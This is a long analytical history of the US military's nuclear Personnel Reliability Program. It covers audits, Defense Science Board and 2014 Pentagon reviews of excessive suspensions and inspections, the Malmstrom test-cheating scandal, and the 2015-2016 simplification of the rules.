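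The department adopted the proposed remedy for peer reporting in full. Everyone in the program had to report behavior in themselves or others that might reduce reliability, and failing to do so could cast doubt on their own reliability. The certifying official had to explain this duty in the initial interview. The rule gave people like Drizpaul's peers a new reason to speak up, but it did less for people like Jelly's peers, who had not recognized what they were hearing. It may also have discouraged late reports, because a sailor who had kept quiet for months would be admitting his own failure to report.

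**Reinvestigation.** The five-year rule removed the differences between the services. The department would have had to change its practice for many critical positions anyway, because in October 1991 the President ordered reinvestigations every five years for people with access to top secret information. By December 1995, the PRP directive applied the five-year rule only to civilian and contractor personnel. The change looks deliberate, because the department also removed a related rule that had required a new investigation when someone changed PRP positions and their last investigation was more than five years old.

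### More criteria and more records

The auditors found decisions that nobody could explain from the file. In response, the department wrote more detailed criteria and required more documents, though fewer than it had first proposed. This was sensible, because commanders need some common standard and a written reason lets someone else question a decision.

But a commander can satisfy a criterion or fill in a form without judging the person any better. A more direct test of that judgment would have been to give several commanders the same anonymized files and compare their decisions. Wide disagreement would have shown that the criteria were too vague, and the commanders could have discussed why they differed. Neither GAO's letter nor the 1993 directive proposed such a test.

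The directive instead relied on inspections and staff visits to keep the program effective and consistent, and required senior officials in each service to review the results periodically. Over the next two decades, inspectors checked the program's records more and more closely.

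## 1993 to 2013: more rules, more inspections and early warnings

After 1993 the Defense Department wrote longer rules for PRP, and the services and individual bases added their own. Inspections multiplied after 2007, when an Air Force crew flew nuclear weapons across the country by mistake. By 2011 outside advisers were warning that the Air Force treated the program largely as an exercise in keeping perfect records. They thought the department's written rules had improved, but they saw little improvement on the bases.

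### From a directive to a regulation with supplements

By January 2001 the department had a separate regulation, DoD 5210.42-R, for the program's detailed procedures. It reissued the regulation in 2006 and amended it in November 2009. The amended text differs from the 1993 directive on several matters that had concerned GAO's auditors.

One was training, which the directive had only recommended. The Department of Defense now made initial and refresher training compulsory and listed the topics.

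The regulation also dropped the "experimental or infrequent" threshold for marijuana use before service. Instead, the certifying official had to consult the competent medical authority and then decide how much the past use affected the person's reliability. The new standard was at least as vague, and it brought a clinician into a question that is only partly medical.

The regulation still did not require commanders to explain every favorable decision, but it gave them a reason to. Once a commander had documented potentially disqualifying information and judged it not disqualifying, nobody had to review it again unless new information emerged. A technician whose file explained an old conviction should therefore not have had to account for it again at every new base.

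In other cases the commander had less discretion. After any alcohol-related incident, the commander had to suspend the person, investigate and request a medical evaluation. A commander who suspected someone of exceeding the labeled dose of an over-the-counter medicine also had to suspend the person and consult the clinician.

The services could add any instructions they considered essential, as long as these did not conflict with the regulation. The Air Force's version was Air Force Manual 10-3902, and lower-level units added their own instructions. The regulation set no explicit limit on how much stricter these additions could be.

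### The 2007 flight from Minot

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Nobody had authorized moving the warheads, and the Pentagon and US Strategic Command asked the Defense Science Board to find out why it had happened.

The Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011) mentions two contributing factors. To save time, staff had taken inventory of the storage facility while preparing the load. People also had different ideas of what counted as verifying a missile's payload. These were failures in handling weapons and had little to do with whether the handlers were stable or trustworthy, so better personnel screening would probably not have prevented the flight.

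The reviews that followed focused on organization, expertise and inspections. In February 2008 the Air Force's own Blue Ribbon Review judged the service's nuclear safety and security sound but in need of strengthening, and called for more standardized inspections. That September a task force led by former Defense Secretary James Schlesinger urged the Air Force to overhaul its inspections and develop more people with nuclear experience. The Defense Science Board's later summary of both reviews includes no finding about PRP.

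### Inspections after Minot

The first complaint about inspections was that they covered too little. Retired General Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff who led the Board's investigation, told senators in February 2008 that the inspections' scope had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

Later that year the Defense Science Board published a fuller study, *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008). The Board questioned the credibility of Air Force inspections because the service's inspectors had passed five nuclear units in 2007 and 2008 that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, inspecting at the same time, had failed. It also recommended that inspectors stop trying to educate or mentor units during an inspection, Inside Defense reported. Two missile bases, Malmstrom in Montana and Warren in Wyoming,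 received unsatisfactory ratings in nuclear surety inspections in late 2008, according to Arms Control Today.

The Defense Science Board reviewed the Air Force's nuclear forces again between August and November 2010 and thought the extra scrutiny had worked but had gone on too long. Minot, which has both bombers and missiles, had only 65 days in 2009 free of inspections, exercises, official visits and similar demands, counting weekends and holidays. It had 25 in the first eight months of 2010. The Board chose Minot as an especially striking example but described the situation at Barksdale and in European units as similar.

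By 2010 even staff assistance visits had become inspections. Specialists were supposed to help with needs the commander had identified, but they usually chose what to examine and reported the results to headquarters, and the commander had to answer each criticism. This probably made it harder for a commander to ask for advice about a doubtful PRP case without having a new problem recorded.

Much of this attention went to PRP records. At one small munitions squadron in Europe, which had one PRP monitor, nine inspectors examined the records of 142 people in the program.

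### What the Board found in 2010

The Board's predecessor committee had made similar criticisms of PRP in 2004, three years before the flight from Minot. The Defense Science Board concluded that the department's guidance had improved significantly since then, but that Air Force practice had deteriorated.

When the Board asked commanders to state the department's standard of reliability, none quoted the "no reasonable doubt" test. Many were trying to remove all doubt, and used suspensions and decertifications to avoid risk.

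The clearest example was medical care off base. The Air Force automatically suspended anyone whom its clinicians referred to an outside doctor or dentist, whatever the reason, until the person reported back and the base clinic cleared them. The department required people to report outside treatment that might affect their performance, but it expected the certifying official to judge whether a suspension was appropriate, which the Air Force's automatic rule prevented.

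The automatic rule has some merit, because a patient who has just had a sedative may not realize that she is impaired. But the Air Force also applied it to routine fillings and checkups, which worsened staff shortages. A typical unit had at most 90 percent of its assigned strength, and it was not unusual for another 10 percent to be suspended, many of them for approved care off base. That would leave about 80 people for every 100 posts. Guards and maintenance crews worked longer and extra shifts to make up the difference. The Board objected that the Air Force was accepting the risk of a serious mistake by an overworked person to avoid the risk of a problem after a dental appointment.

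The Board also thought medical staff had too large a role. Most potentially disqualifying information, including debts, traffic offenses and domestic violence, passed through the clinic. Clinicians have no special expertise in judging whether a string of speeding tickets shows contempt for authority, and a supervisor who sees the person every day is better placed to do so.

The Board also gave a weaker example, warning that someone could permanently lose certification for taking three over-the-counter pills when the recommended dose was two. Under the 2009 text, the extra pill led to compulsory suspension, which was still a heavy response, but permanent removal followed only if the clinician diagnosed drug abuse.

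According to the Board, the guidance on disqualifying medical conditions was vague, so inspectors and clinicians had to interpret it. Standards kept rising because units read one another's inspection reports and treated the inspectors' interpretations as new requirements. If an inspector criticized one base for overlooking an old knee injury, for example, other bases would start searching for old injuries, and the next inspector would expect them to. Every base would then do more work, although the regulation had not changed. The Board knew of a recertification that had gone back as far as a high school football injury. Inspectors also criticized commanders for not personally re-examining their predecessors' decisions.

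These findings rest partly on anecdotes Board members had heard for more than a decade. The Board did not count how many suspensions were justified or how many errors tired people made. Its evidence gives a good picture of what commanders and monitors were doing and why they thought it necessary, but it can't show how much the extra caution helped or harmed safety.

The Board recommended that the Air Force immediately drop PRP restrictions and monitoring that went beyond the department's requirements. It also wanted recertification to cover only the period since the last certification, unless there was a specific, documented reason to look further back.

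### The follow-up in 2012

The Defense Science Board repeated its review between August and December 2012, again with Welch as chairman. Its *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* (2013) describes significant improvement in all the problem areas from 2010 except PRP. By then the written rules on looking back were close to what the Board had recommended, but many units and inspectors were not following them.

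| Matter | Written rule | Practice the Board found or heard about |
|---|---|---|
| Recertification | Go back only to the last certification | Questions about the distant past, sometimes reaching early high school |
| Period that inspectors review | Five years | Files from before the previous certification |
| Inspectors' record checks | To the 95th percentile | Perfection as the only acceptable standard |
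| Care off base | Report treatment that may affect reliability | Suspension until the base clinic clears the person |

At one base, inspectors recorded a major finding because the red stickers that marked people's status measured 1.5 inches instead of the required 2 inches. They largely ignored other evidence of reliability, such as how well people did their jobs. The head of one medical group told the Board that "administrative paperwork and chasing regulations are the focus of PRP".

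Someone who went off base for a routine appointment could wait three to five days to return to duty, even when there had never been any cause for concern. Officially, suspension carried no stigma, but people felt they were letting their colleagues down for no reason.

Recruitment was also difficult. One aircraft maintenance unit in Europe turned away 20 arrivals in a year because they were not acceptable for PRP, and another unit reported losing half the people assigned to a remote squadron. These rejections might mean that screening was catching unfit people, or that the standards had become unreasonable. The Board criticized the Air Force for not checking people before assigning them.

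In 2012 the Defense Department's inspector general was less critical, giving a fairly positive review of Global Strike Command, which the Air Force had created in 2009 to run its nuclear bombers and missiles. Inside Defense reported that the inspector general praised the command's working relationships and its better procedures for filling important nuclear posts. These improvements don't contradict the Board's findings, since a better organized command can still run PRP badly.

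### The workload in 2012

Base-level administrative work for the program took nearly 38,000 hours in 2012, according to the internal Air Force assessment that counted 12,000 airmen in the program. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the figure, the only force-wide one for the paperwork, from an Air Force release.

The 38,000 hours come to only about three hours per airman, or the work of 19 full-time employees at 2,000 hours a year each. The magazine's report doesn't define the hours, and they probably leave out a good deal. The European squadron had one monitor for 142 people. If the whole Air Force had the same ratio and monitors worked on PRP full time, they alone would spend about 170,000 hours a year on it. The 38,000 hours may cover only the extra steps that bases had added, which the Air Force was trying to eliminate when it released the figure.

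Administrative hours also exclude the time that suspended people spent away from nuclear duty. If each of the 12,000 airmen missed one eight-hour day after an outside appointment, they would lose 96,000 hours in total. The published number is therefore a poor measure of the time the program took.

### Why the warnings had little effect

Air Force leaders started to re-examine both inspections and PRP after the 2010 review, according to the Defense Science Board. In a letter to airmen, the Air Force secretary and chief of staff acknowledged that "much work remains". The improvements they cited included new test cables for missile maintainers and more bomber crew chiefs, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Improvements like these are easier to make than changing what commanders expect from inspectors.

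A commander who dropped an unnecessary check saved some work but risked a bad inspection if an inspector disagreed. That risk was serious after the Minot incident, which had ended several commanders' careers. Major General Garrett Harencak, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force headquarters staff, gave a similar explanation in June 2013. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he called PRP "overly bureaucratic" and said people who wanted to pass inspections had added many layers of oversight.

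The Defense Science Board traced a number of the worst practices to instructions from subordinate units, although airmen widely blamed Air Force directives. Improving the Defense Department's regulation did not remove those instructions, so in 2013 the Board asked the Air Force to consider suspending all of its own PRP guidance, at every level, that exceeded the department's requirements.

A later independent review, published by the Department of Defense (2014), blamed disappointing results across the nuclear forces on a lack of clear ownership of the nuclear mission at a level high enough to change the culture and see reforms through. This may well have contributed to PRP's problems, but it doesn't explain why PRP was the one area that failed to improve.

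Pressure from inspections explains that difference better. Commanders described it to the Board. Harencak, who was responsible for fixing the problem, agreed, but he was answering a question about the Board's report, so his view was not entirely independent. Nobody tested the explanation, for example by exempting some bases from the extra checks and guaranteeing that inspectors would not penalize them. Minot cannot be the whole cause either, because the Board and its predecessor had watched PRP reforms fade for more than 15 years.

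## 2014: two Pentagon reviews find a program built around inspections

In February 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces, an independent one led by retired officers and an internal one led by his department. Both teams concluded that the military was running the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) badly, with too much paperwork and too little tolerance of risk, much as the Defense Science Board had warned since 2011. They also described the program's daily routines in more detail than the Board had, and the independent team reported how people on the bases had learned to get around those routines.

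### The cheating at Malmstrom

Hagel acted after a bad year for the missile force. In April 2013 the Air Force suspended 19 launch officers at Minot, and in August Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, failed an inspection, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Investigator praised Air Force's nuclear unit* (2014). In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom had cheated on a proficiency test.

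Air Force investigators were working on a drug case against 11 officers at six bases when they learned that a Malmstrom launch officer had allegedly texted test answers to 16 colleagues, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom*. By late March, 100 officers had come under suspicion, although investigators could not substantiate the allegations against nine of them, the magazine reported in *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up*.

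The investigators judged that 79 officers had behaved unacceptably. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gave this breakdown:

| Conduct | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
| Both sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |

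Malmstrom had about 190 launch officers, so the 79 were roughly two in five. Four officers led the cheating, and three of them were also under investigation for drug use.

Launch officers hold critical positions, so a commander had certified each one as reliable, and each had a duty to report colleagues' misconduct. Dozens of officers must have known about the cheating, yet the investigators thought it might never have been discovered without the drug case, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*.

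It is less clear that the program had certified the wrong people. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said the cheating had never put the safety or security of the nuclear force at risk, according to Stars and Stripes' *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*. He had an interest in saying so, but an officer who shares test answers may still be sober, stable and careful with nuclear weapons.

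The tests also put unusual pressure on the crews, because commanders expected perfect scores and used them to judge an officer's prospects. According to the investigators' report, as quoted in the Observer-Reporter, leaders pressed young officers for high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for those who might fall short. The Air Force removed nine of the wing's leaders for poor supervision, although none had cheated, and the wing commander resigned.

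When two in five people in a unit break the same rule, stricter individual screening is unlikely to solve the problem, because replacements would face the same pressure. The case is much better evidence about peer reporting, since the duty to report did little good at Malmstrom once a large share of the officers had something to hide.

### Two teams and how they worked

Hagel chose retired General Larry Welch, who had chaired the Defense Science Board's earlier studies, and retired Admiral John Harvey to lead the independent review. The Department of Defense later released their report, dated June 2, 2014. Every page of the public copy is marked "DRAFT".

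Their ten-member team visited six Navy and seven Air Force nuclear field activities, along with headquarters and support organizations. They spoke to people ranging from first-term enlisted personnel to senior commanders, read earlier reports, and formed what they called professional judgments. They were as interested in people's perceptions as in facts, reasoning that "attitudes and beliefs drive behavior".

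Madelyn Creedon, then an assistant secretary of defense, led the internal review with Rear Admiral Peter Fanta and Sergeant Major Patrick Alston. In *Statement of the Honorable Madelyn Creedon*, Creedon (2015) told senators that 96 people had worked on it for three months and talked to more than 1,500 others, individually and in small groups, without supervisors present. The team visited all the operational nuclear sites in the continental United States and some of the forces in Europe.

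The internal report remains classified. Its contents are known from Creedon's testimony, a short official summary, and GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), the public version of a classified audit. The Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review* (2014) describes how the services ran PRP as "unduly burdensome, overly technical, and excessively risk-averse". Creedon said the two teams largely agreed, though hers concentrated on the services and Welch and Harvey's focused more on the Secretary's own office.

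Neither team drew a statistical sample. Interviews at many bases are a good way to learn which practices exist, and a practice that both teams found repeatedly is probably common. But they cannot show what share of suspensions were unnecessary, or how many unfit people the program missed.

The two reviews also aren't independent confirmations, because the teams worked during the same months, visited many of the same places and read the same earlier studies. Welch had been making similar complaints about PRP for several years, so he was unlikely to have an open mind.

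Welch's earlier work also points to a weakness in the method. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted that his April 2013 report had called the nuclear force "professional, disciplined, committed" the same month the Air Force suspended the 19 officers at Minot. The newspaper could not determine whether Air Force leaders had read the report too favorably or Welch had missed signs of trouble. Reviewers who rely on conversation will probably hear a lot about tedious paperwork, which people want fixed, and very little about cheating, which they want to hide. The method is therefore better at finding PRP's excesses than at finding cases where the program failed to catch someone.

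### A year of inspections at Minot

Welch and Harvey reported that the 91st Missile Wing at Minot went through 32 inspections and similar events in 2013. These took up more than 100 days of the year and 293 "leadership days", counting only squadron commanders and their superiors. If a leadership day means one commander occupied for one day, the events took up the time of almost three commanders on each of those days, on average. These figures exclude 59 other visits, by groups ranging from members of Congress to a French delegation.

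Few of those events were nuclear surety inspections, the ones that cover PRP. According to GAO, the services inspected each nuclear unit about every 18 months, so normally no more than one of the 32 would be a scheduled surety inspection. The total also includes the wing's own rehearsals for outside inspections. It therefore measures how much time the wing spent on inspections and preparing for them, not how much time PRP took.

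The Navy had similar trouble at some shore facilities. When Welch and Harvey's team arrived at the missile maintenance unit at Bangor, the unit had hosted outside inspectors for five consecutive weeks and recorded 100 outside inspections in the past year.

A single surety inspection could bring 90 inspectors from three organizations to an Air Force wing in the United States, and as many as 150 inspectors to a unit in Europe. At the small munitions squadrons in Europe, the inspectors examining a function sometimes outnumbered the people who performed it.

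During the PRP part of an inspection, inspectors went through hundreds of personnel and medical files. GAO reported that they considered whether the commander and medical staff had made the right decision about each person. A unit could receive a deficiency for improperly certifying someone even if that person had done the job without problems. According to GAO's account of the internal review, inspectors also cited errors that had nothing to do with reliability, such as filling out a form in the wrong color of ink.

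GAO does not say how often inspectors cited anyone for ink, so the example may be an extreme one. The commanders' accounts are more telling. By 2014 the Pentagon's directive had dropped most of the extra demands that kept PRP files spotless, but Welch and Harvey found no commander who had ordered an end to the old practices. Most commanders acknowledged that they kept these practices to protect themselves against inspection findings, not because the practices told them anything useful about their people. This admission is better evidence of their motives than an outsider's guess, because it reflects poorly on them.

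### Rejected recruits and repeated screening

The Air Force still assigned people to nuclear jobs largely without considering whether they would qualify for PRP. At some units with special conditions and many PRP positions, commanders rejected 40 to 50 percent of the people assigned. Each rejection could leave the position empty for another 60 to 90 days, and the replacement then needed a long time to qualify.

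If half of all candidates fail and each replacement faces the same odds, a unit will average one rejection for every position it fills, and each rejection adds 60 to 90 days. One position in four will have at least two rejections in a row and stand empty for an extra four to six months. At a 40 percent rejection rate, the average delay per position is 40 to 60 days.

Air Force officials told GAO that the early screening was unreliable partly because the commander of the unit a candidate was leaving did the first review of the paperwork. That commander often had no nuclear experience, applied the standards too strictly or too loosely, and often did the review late. The nuclear unit could therefore lose good candidates it never heard about and receive people who should have been rejected months earlier.

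Some delays affected people who were already in the program. Welch and Harvey described a competent medical authority who served four nuclear sites and had introduced an unwritten rule. Staff had to review each newcomer's full PRP records, even if the person had been in the program for years, and attach a cover sheet listing every past issue they found, however old.

The rule could keep a qualified person from useful work for six to eight weeks, or 3 to 4 percent of a four-year assignment. It conflicted with both the Defense Department's directive and the Air Force's, but nobody in the chain of command had objected.

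Welch and Harvey thought the clinician was plainly trying to avoid criticism from inspectors, but they don't report the clinician's own explanation. A doctor who has to vouch for a stranger has a fair reason to read the file. Reading it should take only hours, though, so much of the delay may have come from collecting records or waiting in line. In any case, an unwritten rule is hard to get rid of, because nobody could find it by comparing the official manuals and rewriting them would not repeal it.

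### One eye appointment

Suppose a sergeant in a nuclear munitions squadron sees an eye doctor in town for a routine exam. The table shows the steps that would follow, as Welch and Harvey and GAO described them, and compares them with the Pentagon's rules at the time.

| Stage | Common practice | Did a Pentagon rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The unit suspends her from nuclear duty because the appointment is off base | No. Her commander was supposed to judge whether the treatment called for a suspension |
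| Return to the clinic | She reports to the base medical staff, whatever the appointment was for | No. She had to report treatment that might affect her reliability |
| Record review | Medical staff check for anything potentially disqualifying before they clear her | Not for a routine visit with no effect on her work |
| Reinstatement | The unit returns her to duty once the clinic has cleared her | No. She would not have needed it without the suspension |
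| Later inspection | Inspectors read her file and may fault the decision to return her to duty | No. They could read relevant records, but had to refer questionable entries to the clinician |

Some of this had a medical reason. Eye doctors often widen the pupils with drops that temporarily blur vision and make the eyes sensitive to light, and nobody should inspect a weapon component with blurred vision. But the drops wear off within a day, and not every exam involves them. The sergeant could have told her supervisor that her eyes were dilated and done other work that afternoon. Under the common practice, she instead stayed off duty until the clinic had dealt with her case, which in 2012 could take three to five days after a routine appointment.

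Her absence might matter a good deal at a small unit. A munitions squadron in Europe with 130 to 140 positions might have only two or three sergeants of the right grade to perform or supervise essential operations. Sometimes only one of them was qualified and available for a critical function such as command and control, and if she was that sergeant, the exam left the squadron with no one to perform it.

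Even if she stayed on base, some installations would have made her surrender her identification card or flight-line badge to collect her medical records. After the appointment, she would have waited for the clinic's PRP monitor to tell her unit that nothing potentially disqualifying had happened. These rules applied to everyone, including the commanders of wings and submarines.

Units also suspended people for other ordinary events. A broken finger or sprained ankle was enough, on the grounds that the person might get hurt again at work. Every five years, when investigators repeated someone's security investigation, the unit suspended that person until officials had settled the clearance, even if nobody had any reason to question it.

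### Avoiding the doctor and "playing the card"

According to Welch and Harvey, people responded to easy suspensions in two opposite ways. Some especially conscientious people skipped exams and treatment they needed because they did not want to leave colleagues to cover for them, even though by common sense their conditions would not have affected their reliability. Others found they could get out of alerts, watches or guard shifts by saying they were stressed, since a commander afraid to use his own judgment would suspend them. People called this "playing the card", and a trainee could do it in technical school to avoid a nuclear assignment altogether.

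Both habits made the program's information worse. Someone who never saw a doctor had a clean file, and a suspension for stress could mean either serious trouble or just a dislike of night shifts. Commanders therefore removed some healthy people and learned less about the health of those who stayed. The extra work probably fell on conscientious people, who were also the least likely to seek treatment.

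Welch and Harvey did not count either group. Claims of stress were particularly hard to assess because some were surely true, and PRP depends on people admitting stress. A commander who treated every claim as an excuse might send someone like Patrick Jelly, the Marine who shot himself at Bangor in 1989, back to a guard tower. A short suspension followed by a proper conversation would be a reasonable response, but some units suspended people without following up.

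Avoided care is the more worrying of the two effects, because a commander can see a suspension and ask about it but can't tell when a technician has avoided making an appointment. Without treatment, a small problem may also grow worse until it affects her work.

### The case for caution

Defenders of the extra steps had some good arguments besides the risk that patients will not notice their own impairment. A fixed rule is simple to follow and doesn't require a 20-year-old to decide which side effects matter. It also protects a junior airman from a short-staffed supervisor who would rather not hear about a new prescription.

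Checking records is also useful because it can reveal that a unit skipped an important step. Welch and Harvey acknowledged that inspectors had found people who returned to duty without following the proper procedure.

On medicines, Welch and Harvey replied that the program focused on the smaller danger. In 2010 the Defense Science Board had asked commanders and PRP monitors to compare the risk from a prescribed medicine, or from the first use of an over-the-counter one, with the risk from the stresses of work, family and money. They considered the stresses by far the greater concern, and interviews in 2014 produced the same answer. Yet much of the extra procedure concerned medical care.

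This is a sensible reason to pay more attention to stress, but it doesn't show how much checking medicines need. The respondents may have rated medicines as a small risk partly because the existing checks kept it small. They also had an interest in the answer because they had to carry out the checks. It would be better to compare the risk each additional check removes with the burden it adds.

For instance, if one off-base appointment in 200 left someone impaired without realizing it, automatic suspensions would remove 200 people from duty to keep one impaired person from working. At three days each, the suspensions would add up to 600 days of work that tired colleagues would have to cover. If the proportion were one in 20, the total would be only 60 days. Neither the Board nor Welch and Harvey estimated the real proportion, though clinics had the records to attempt it.

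The stated reason for keeping paper copies of records alongside electronic ones was that the computers might fail. Welch and Harvey noted that many other organizations manage this risk without paper. They found it more credible that paper was kept because it made it easier for inspectors to read a person's record from beginning to end. Easier inspection was probably the main practical effect, but the reviewers offer no direct evidence of why the requirement began.

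In place of the medical procedures, the reviewers proposed that people tell their supervisor or commander about anything relevant after any medical appointment, on or off base. The commander would then decide what to do, and anyone who failed to report would face ordinary military discipline. The obvious objection is that officers at Malmstrom had the same duty to report and kept quiet for months, until a drug investigation exposed them.

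Still, the heavy procedures had not uncovered the cheating either. It is much easier to report a dental appointment, particularly if you expect to go straight back to work, than to report a friend for misconduct. People would probably report medical visits more honestly if reporting them had milder consequences, but there is little reason to expect the same for serious misconduct.

### Recommendations

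Welch and Harvey concluded that PRP as the services ran it was "enormously wasteful" and "harmful" and did "not achieve its intended purpose". Their evidence of waste is strong, because they described specific delays and commanders admitted that many steps existed to satisfy inspectors. Their evidence of harm is reasonable but anecdotal. Their evidence that the program failed in its purpose is much weaker, because they did not examine how many unreliable people it had removed or missed.

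Many of their proposals would take work away from clinics and monitors and return decisions to commanders:

- Inspectors should check that units have procedures for informing the commander and acting on the information, and should stop auditing individual records.
- Only people with direct access to nuclear systems, or those who perform nuclear command and control, should need PRP certification.
- People should stay qualified when they move to a new base, unless there is an explicit reason for doubt.
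- Commanders should suspend someone only for cause, and not because there might turn out to be a cause.
- The services should drop every administrative requirement that goes beyond the Defense Department's directive.

Welch and Harvey also wanted to take nuclear guards out of PRP. They considered it redundant for guards because existing rules on the use of force already required commanders to keep checking whether each guard was fit to carry a weapon, and to withdraw the authority to carry one when necessary. They did not compare the two standards in detail, and the two may not fully overlap. For example, a guard might be safe with a rifle but deep in debt and open to a bribe.

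The proposal on suspensions would be hard to apply as written. Suspension is useful because it lets a commander act before the facts are clear. If the police arrest a technician for drunk driving on Saturday, her commander has good reason to keep her away from weapons on Monday, even though she may be innocent. Welch and Harvey did not define "cause". If an arrest or a new sedative counts as cause, the proposal would mainly stop automatic suspensions for routine appointments and investigations, which seems to be what they intended.

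Ending record audits would give units less reason to spend their time perfecting files, but it would also end the kind of file review that GAO had used to find unexplained decisions in 1992. An inspector who looks only at procedures can confirm that a commander receives the right information but may learn little about how well the commander uses it. Welch and Harvey's recommendations on PRP include no other way to check the quality of individual decisions.

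The internal team also wanted a simpler PRP. Creedon listed this among the key recommendations, along with an overhaul of inspections and a rigorous self-assessment program, so that units could find and fix their own problems. She also wanted the services to let leaders learn from mistakes. Self-assessment depends on that, because a unit that expects punishment for every error it reports has little reason to look for errors.

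The Air Force had already begun some of this work. The U.S. Air Force article *DOD, Air Force nuclear force reviews consistent with force improvement efforts* lists the removal of unnecessary PRP hurdles among the first fixes from the service's Force Improvement Program, which relied on suggestions from people in the field.

Hagel announced the results of both reviews on November 14, 2014, Arms Control Today reported. By then about 17,000 people were in PRP, according to the Department of Defense's *Implementing Changes to the Nuclear Enterprise*. Hagel ordered the department to reconsider who needed to be in the program and to write new rules that would stop inspectors from questioning medical professionals' judgments. Inspectors would look at how units certified people instead of repeating the medical reviews.

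Three days later, in a memo titled *Nuclear Enterprise Review Corrective Action Implementation* (2014), he told the Pentagon's office for cost assessment and program evaluation to track the recommendations from both reviews and to analyze whether the changes were working and would last.

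## 2015 to 2026: the program is simplified, and what later audits found

Between 2014 and 2017, the Defense Department and the services dropped many of the steps that the two 2014 reviews had criticized. They made commanders solely accountable for deciding who was reliable, took Air Force guards out of the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), and told inspectors to question people before opening their files. In its 2017 report, GAO confirmed these changes and reported that officials viewed them favorably, but it had no measurements of whether the nuclear force had become more or less reliable.

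| Matter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extra local rules | Services could add what they considered essential, and bases added more | Procedures allowed, new requirements forbidden |
| Information that appears to justify removal | Immediate temporary decertification | Commander decides whether to suspend |
| First file review for Air Force newcomers | Commander of the unit they were leaving | Central office |
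| Air Force nuclear guards | PRP plus Arming and Use of Force | Arming and Use of Force only |
| Inspection of each nuclear unit | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
| PRP part of an inspection | Hundreds of files | Interviews and scenarios, with files as a follow-up |

### The Air Force starts early

The Air Force announced a rewritten PRP manual on February 27, 2014, the same month Hagel ordered the reviews and before the reviewers had reported. Colón-Francia and Fortner (2014), in *AF improves its personnel reliability program*, reported for the service's public affairs agency that the rewrite would set one standard for the whole Air Force and eliminate supplementary PRP instructions below headquarters level. The Defense Science Board had traced many of the worst practices to such instructions. Colonel Zannis Pappas, who spoke for the program, said the Board's 2013 report and complaints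 from airmen had prompted the effort.

The duty to report remained broad. Pappas said that an airman in PRP must tell the commander about a pending divorce, and advised, "when in doubt, report it." He also valued PRP as a way to ensure that something as subjective as reliability is "objectively evaluated, managed and documented". A commander can record when an airman mentioned the divorce and what they discussed, but judging whether the divorce is distracting the airman on duty is still subjective.

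Colón-Francia and Fortner also explained that the Air Force's figure of 38,000 hours of base-level work in 2012 covers the time that commanders, PRP monitors, medical staff and personnel offices spent managing and carrying out the program. It therefore includes more than the extra steps that bases had added.

### The Pentagon's new rules

The Department of Defense issued its new manual on January 13, 2015. Its central rule makes the commander "exclusively accountable" for deciding whether someone is fit for nuclear duty. The services and their units may write procedures to carry out the manual, but they may not add requirements. A Pentagon official reviews each service's rules for consistency with the manual.

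Making one person accountable should reduce the influence of clinicians and inspectors, whom commanders had been trying to satisfy. But it may not make commanders less cautious, because the new rule doesn't change which mistakes they are likely to be blamed for. A commander who keeps a technician on duty will take the blame if she later does something dangerous. If he removes her, nobody is likely to blame him for a mistake by a colleague who was tired from covering her shifts.

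The end of temporary decertification gave commanders more discretion. According to GAO, the old rules required a commander to temporarily decertify a person immediately after receiving information that was, or appeared to be, a reason for decertification. Under the new manual, the commander can look into the matter first and decide whether the person stays on duty in the meantime.

The department kept a few automatic suspensions. Suspected suicidal behavior leads to suspension until the person has had a mental health assessment, and an alcohol-related incident leads to suspension until the commander has looked into it. These exceptions are reasonable because a few days' delay in suspending someone could be disastrous, and the suspension is short if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. They still depend on somebody speaking up, and nobody did about Patrick Jelly at Bangor.

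### What the annual reports count

The manual also contains a form for the services' annual reports to the Pentagon. It has nine headings for decertifications, compared with six in Abrams's tables from the 1980s, and it separates physical illness from mental and personality disorders. The services also report how many people regained their eligibility.

But the form does not record suspensions, or candidates whom commanders rejected before certification. Suspensions matter more than they used to, because they can last up to a year and now cover cases that would once have led to a temporary decertification. A technician could be suspended from nuclear duty for ten months and return without being counted as a removal, so the annual figures would not show a rise in suspensions.

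The omission also makes the reform hard to judge, because the reviewers in 2014 had complained mainly about needless suspensions and the rejection of newcomers, and the form covers neither. Individual bases must track their suspensions, so they have the information, but the annual report does not require them to total it.

### Nine essential elements

The Joint Staff, which supports the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, worked with the services to pick out the requirements that mattered most. GAO lists the nine they chose. A person must:

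1. be a US citizen;
2. hold a security clearance, with a new investigation every five years;
3. be fully qualified for the position;
4. have the commander verify their reliability before the assignment begins;
5. be under continuous observation by peers, supervisors and the commander;
6. have their personnel file checked;
7. undergo a medical evaluation;
8. have a personal interview with the commander;
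9. show the character and competence for the job, including allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons.

The department made these elements binding on everyone in a nuclear reliability program when it reissued its governing instruction in April 2016. It also changed "personnel reliability program" to "personnel reliability assurance" in the title, because there would now be more than one program.

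A short list makes unnecessary steps easier to recognize. For example, no element on it requires suspending someone after every dental appointment or reviewing their high school injuries. However, the Joint Staff took the elements from existing requirements, and GAO describes no study of which ones best identify unreliable people.

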